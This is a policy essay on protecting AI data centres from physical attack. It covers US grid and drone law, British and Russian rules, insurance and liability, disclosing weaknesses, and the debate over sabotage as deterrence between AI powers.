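Regulators responded to the Metcalf attack with CIP-014, a binding physical security standard for the electricity grid. Owners of large transmission substations must identify those that could destabilise the wider grid if an attacker disabled them, and have an outside party check the list. For each substation on it, the owner must assess the threats, prepare a security plan and have an outside party review both. The standard does not prescribe particular walls or cameras, so companies can adapt their plans as threats change.

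CIP-014 is meant to protect the grid rather than any one customer. If a substation is vital to the single data centre it supplies but unimportant to the region, the standard does not require its owner to protect it. After the attack in Moore County, federal regulators asked the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's standards, whether CIP-014 should cover more substations. In 2023 the corporation advised against a general expansion but recommended clearer rules for assessing risk.

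A data centre's owner therefore has to find out whether the standard covers the substations its site depends on. Bloomberg Government reports that some owners are building their own substations. This gives them control over how the substations are protected, but also makes them responsible for repairs and spare parts.

### Who may stop a drone

American data centre owners generally may not shoot down or jam an approaching drone. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so destroying one can be a serious crime, and the Communications Act bans private jamming. Four federal agencies warned private owners in 2020 that even detecting drones can break surveillance laws if the equipment intercepts signals between a drone and its pilot.

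The power to stop drones belongs mainly to the Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security departments, each for particular places and missions. A defence law signed in December 2025 extended this power to state and local police with the required training and certification, but not to private security guards.

These limits are reasonable, because a falling drone can injure people and a jammer can disrupt emergency radios or passing aircraft. But a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in 72 seconds, so officers who have to drive to the site will usually arrive too late. Permanent police protection could make sense for a few essential sites, but most owners will have to rely on passive protection, early warning and the ability to recover.

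In 2016 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to create a process for owners of certain sites to request limits on drone flights overhead. The agency had still not proposed the rule nine years later, when the president ordered it to do so. Such limits would make it easier to tell innocent flights from suspicious ones, but would not physically stop anyone.

### Britain's designation and Russia's decree

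Britain made data centres a separate critical infrastructure sector in September 2024. The government promised operators a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, better access to the security agencies and help coordinating the response to an incident. The decision did not place new legal duties on operators.

The duties were to come from separate legislation. TechRadar's *The UK data center Critical National Infrastructure* predicted that designation and a forthcoming bill would together force data centres to meet higher security standards. The government introduced that bill, which mainly concerns computer security, in November 2025. It would cover most data centres of at least 1 megawatt, a threshold about a thousandth of the capacity of the largest AI site on Epoch AI's list. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government still described Britain as "weighing" new requirements.

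In late August 2026, Russian President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones. Antoniuk reports that the decree covers energy, telecoms, transport and utilities. According to Russian media, the new rules also affect data centres, especially those that serve government agencies, banks and major service providers.

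| | United States | Britain | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of data centres | Partly in each of two existing sectors | Separate critical sector since 2024 | Some affected by rules for critical infrastructure, according to Russian media |
| Main method | Voluntary guidance and contract terms | Government support, with a bill to add duties | Duty to protect sites |
| Strongest government power | Excluding a supplier from federal work | Fines proposed in the bill | Temporary control of the facility |

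The threat of a takeover gives Russian owners a strong reason to spend money on protection, but it may also lead them to choose measures an inspector can easily see, such as a net over the roof, rather than a tested backup in another city. Drones hit the first Yandex site less than seven weeks after the decree was issued. Owners had hardly had time to design new defences by then, let alone build them, so the damage there does not show that the policy failed.

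### The case for and against binding standards

The main argument for binding standards is that owners do not bear all the losses, so they may not pay for protection that would be worthwhile for society. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy makes this argument about computer security. The American Security Project wants federal minimum standards for both physical and computer security. Justice, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, says that voluntary company measures are not enough.

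Their case is stronger because the industry is concentrated, with three companies holding 63 per cent of the market, according to CyberScoop. Montgomery testified that an accidental fault in one Amazon region in October 2025 disrupted banks, an airline and telecoms companies, and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day. Amazon's customers could not have prevented that fault, and most had little power to negotiate a more reliable service.

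Foreign strikes have also led more writers to call for government attention to the physical security of data centres. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urge governments to treat data centres as critical infrastructure, spread them out and stop treating their protection as purely a computer security issue. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, wants policymakers to consider the buildings as well as the data.

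The main arguments against such rules are cost and delay. In the earlier example, a $2 billion site provided $400 million of value a year, so opening it a month late would cost about $33 million. If a rule caused that delay and then halved a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an attack that would cost society $1 billion, it would save $10 million on average over 20 years, less than a third of the cost of the delay. The rule would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of attack were above about 0.33 per cent. A standard that owners knew about before they designed the site might cause no delay, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

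People in industry worry about overlapping rules. Mayer told the House subcommittee that several agencies already regulate the supply chain for communications equipment, sometimes by different standards, and asked Congress to align existing powers instead of adding requirements. Algeier made a similar complaint about a 2022 law on reporting computer attacks, saying the proposed regulations were so broad that CISA would receive more information than it could process.

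The American Security Project supports federal standards but shares some of these concerns. It argues that disjointed rules slow construction and concentrate the market, which creates single points of failure for the whole country. It proposes one federal framework. That would help only if the framework replaced some of the existing rules, and the states might not agree to give theirs up.

Rules can also become outdated quickly. The government last finalised its national infrastructure protection plan in 2013, and Montgomery wants Congress to require updates every two years. A 2013 rule that specified cooling equipment would be useless for today's liquid-cooled racks. A requirement to restore essential services within a set time would stay useful for longer, because it lets owners choose between stronger buildings, spare parts and a second site.

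Binding standards are therefore easiest to justify if they cover only services whose failure would seriously harm the public and require those services to be restored within a set time. A rule for every AI site would be harder to justify, because the owner of a site that trains models for its own use bears most of the losses from an outage and already has a good reason to limit them.

### Who pays after an attack

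The owner of an attacked data centre usually pays for the damage first, and whether an insurer reimburses them can depend on who attacked. Ordinary property policies commonly exclude war, so they may pay nothing after a missile strike. Owners can buy separate cover for terrorism, political violence or war.

A dispute over whether an insurance policy's war exclusion applies can take years. The drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after a 2017 computer attack that the US government blamed on Russia, and its insurers argued that the exclusion applied. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, and the remaining parties settled in January 2024. The ruling concerned particular policies, and insurers have since rewritten many exclusions for computer attacks. The owner of a burned data centre could face the same argument if nobody could prove whether the attackers worked for a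 state.

In the United States, a federal programme shares insurers' losses from terrorism, but it would do little after an attack on one data centre. It applies only if the government certifies the attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer must then bear losses up to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums would therefore bear the first $200 million, the same amount that six idle months would cost at the Harrises' $2 billion site.

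The price of cover depends on how likely the insurer thinks an attack is. Suppose it sells $200 million of cover and charges twice the average yearly cost of claims, to allow for staff costs, profit and the risk of several losses at once.

| Insurer's estimate of the yearly chance | Yearly price of the cover |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | $40,000 |
| 0.1% | $400,000 |
| 1% | $4 million |

A nearby strike could move a site from the second row to the third overnight, and some insurers might refuse to cover it at any price. Insurers could encourage protection by charging less for well-defended sites, but there is so little evidence about which defences prevent attacks that they have better reason to reward fire walls, spare parts and tested recovery plans.

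Customers are often worse protected than owners. Cloud companies commonly compensate them with credits against future bills, which may be tiny compared with their losses. A shop that pays $1,000 a month for its servers might receive a $1,000 credit after losing $50,000 in sales.

Yandex has changed its user agreement to list drone attacks as events outside its responsibility. The clause moves the risk to customers, who have no say in how the company protects its buildings. It may not protect Yandex from every claim, because Russian law excuses a business from liability for breaking a contract only if an extraordinary and unavoidable event caused the breach. A customer could argue that an attack was foreseeable after months of strikes, or that Yandex could have had a backup even if it could not have avoided the attack.

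It would be fairer to hold cloud companies responsible for preparing for an attack than for failing to stop one. No cloud company can promise to stop an air force, but it can promise to keep a copy of a customer's data in another region and to compensate the customer if that copy does not exist. A customer who declined to buy this service would bear the loss.

Responsibility is even less clear abroad. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines the US government's duties toward privately owned American data centres in other countries, or who is liable if a war disrupts them. Companies building there have to settle these questions in their contracts with host governments and customers.

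### How much to publish about weaknesses

The Harrises redacted the methods in their paper, which kept the details from would-be attackers but also from engineers who could have checked the $20,000 estimate. Security specialists have debated for decades whether to publish such details. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, argued in 2007 that public scrutiny is the only reliable way to improve security, because companies may ignore a flaw as long as it stays secret.

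That reasoning works better for software than for buildings. Peter Swire, a law professor, argued in 2004 that secrecy helps most when attacks are rare and attackers have few chances to learn from earlier attempts. Hackers can test a common program thousands of times, so hiding a flaw achieves little. Someone attacking a data centre may get only one attempt, and a published method could help them avoid a mistake that would have stopped them.

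Physical repairs can also take far longer than software fixes. Google's security researchers usually give software companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A data centre that needs a new power transformer faces an average wait of 128 weeks in America, almost ten times as long. If a simple addition is enough, as the Harrises' operator believed, a deadline of a few months might be reasonable.

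The American grid provides evidence for both sides. The Metcalf attack received little national attention until *The Wall Street Journal* described it in February 2014, and federal regulators ordered a physical security standard about a month later. Soon afterwards the newspaper reported on a confidential federal study of the grid's weaknesses, though it withheld the names of the most important sites. Cheryl LaFleur, then acting head of the federal energy regulator, condemned the article as irresponsible and said it could help attackers.

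The public needed to know that the danger was serious and that the rules were inadequate, but not which sites were weakest. Researchers studying data centres can likewise publish the likely length of an outage, the effect on the public and the general kind of remedy, while giving the details only to owners and the government. A second team with access to them could then say publicly whether it agreed.

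Since 2002, American law has allowed companies to give the Department of Homeland Security information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure and have it exempted from public-records requests. But this reporting is voluntary. Requiring companies to report serious physical intrusions confidentially, and publishing yearly totals, would produce a count of attempts, which nobody has now.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

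Some strategists think the vulnerability of AI data centres could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other.

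Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone, so rivals would rather sabotage such a project than accept either result. They could begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. If every government expects this response, none gains by racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy.

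Hendrycks and his co-authors want sabotage to remain a credible threat. They want governments to make this arrangement more stable by agreeing on which steps would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities and making projects easier to inspect. The Harrises instead want the United States to deter sabotage by tracing it and threatening to retaliate.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important flaw. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to respond to an attack that everybody would notice, whereas a state that sabotages an AI project strikes first, to prevent something that has not yet happened. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the analogy soon after the paper appeared and warned that threats of sabotage could make a crisis less stable. The attacker might intend a limited warning, but the owner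 of the damaged site might see it as an act of war.

Rivals also have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could miss a breakthrough, in which case deterrence fails, or mistake ordinary progress for one, leading a state to attack for no good reason. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not require perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. They are right that perfect information is unnecessary, but a government that tolerates errors needs a way to stop a mistaken strike from becoming a war.

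Blaming a state for an outage it did not cause could start a conflict. Suppose large AI sites have 50 long outages in a decade and a foreign state causes one. Investigators correctly rule out a state attack in 95 per cent of the others and have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the real one. On average they will wrongly blame a state about 2.5 times and rightly blame one 0.9 times, so almost three in four accusations will be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever accidents and ordinary crimes greatly outnumber state attacks.

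Cheap attacks make sabotage harder to deter, because deterrence depends on only a few governments being capable of it. If one trained person with $20,000 could disable a major site, that capability would be widespread. A government could not assume that a rival state was responsible for an attack, and a third party might attack to set two rivals against each other.

Sabotage may also achieve less than the theory requires. Yandex reported that its supercomputers survived the strikes and were moved to other sites. A project with checkpoints stored elsewhere would lose chips and time but keep the training progress saved in them. To stop the project permanently, a rival might have to strike many sites repeatedly, and a campaign like that would be much harder to keep limited.

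If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a state that hardens and disperses its data centres could alarm rivals by making it harder for them to stop a dangerous project. But the same measures protect hospital records and people's wages from fires, criminals and ordinary wars. Governments could resolve part of this conflict by strengthening the services the public relies on and opening the largest training projects to inspection. Inspections could reassure rivals without requiring either side to leave its data centres vulnerable.
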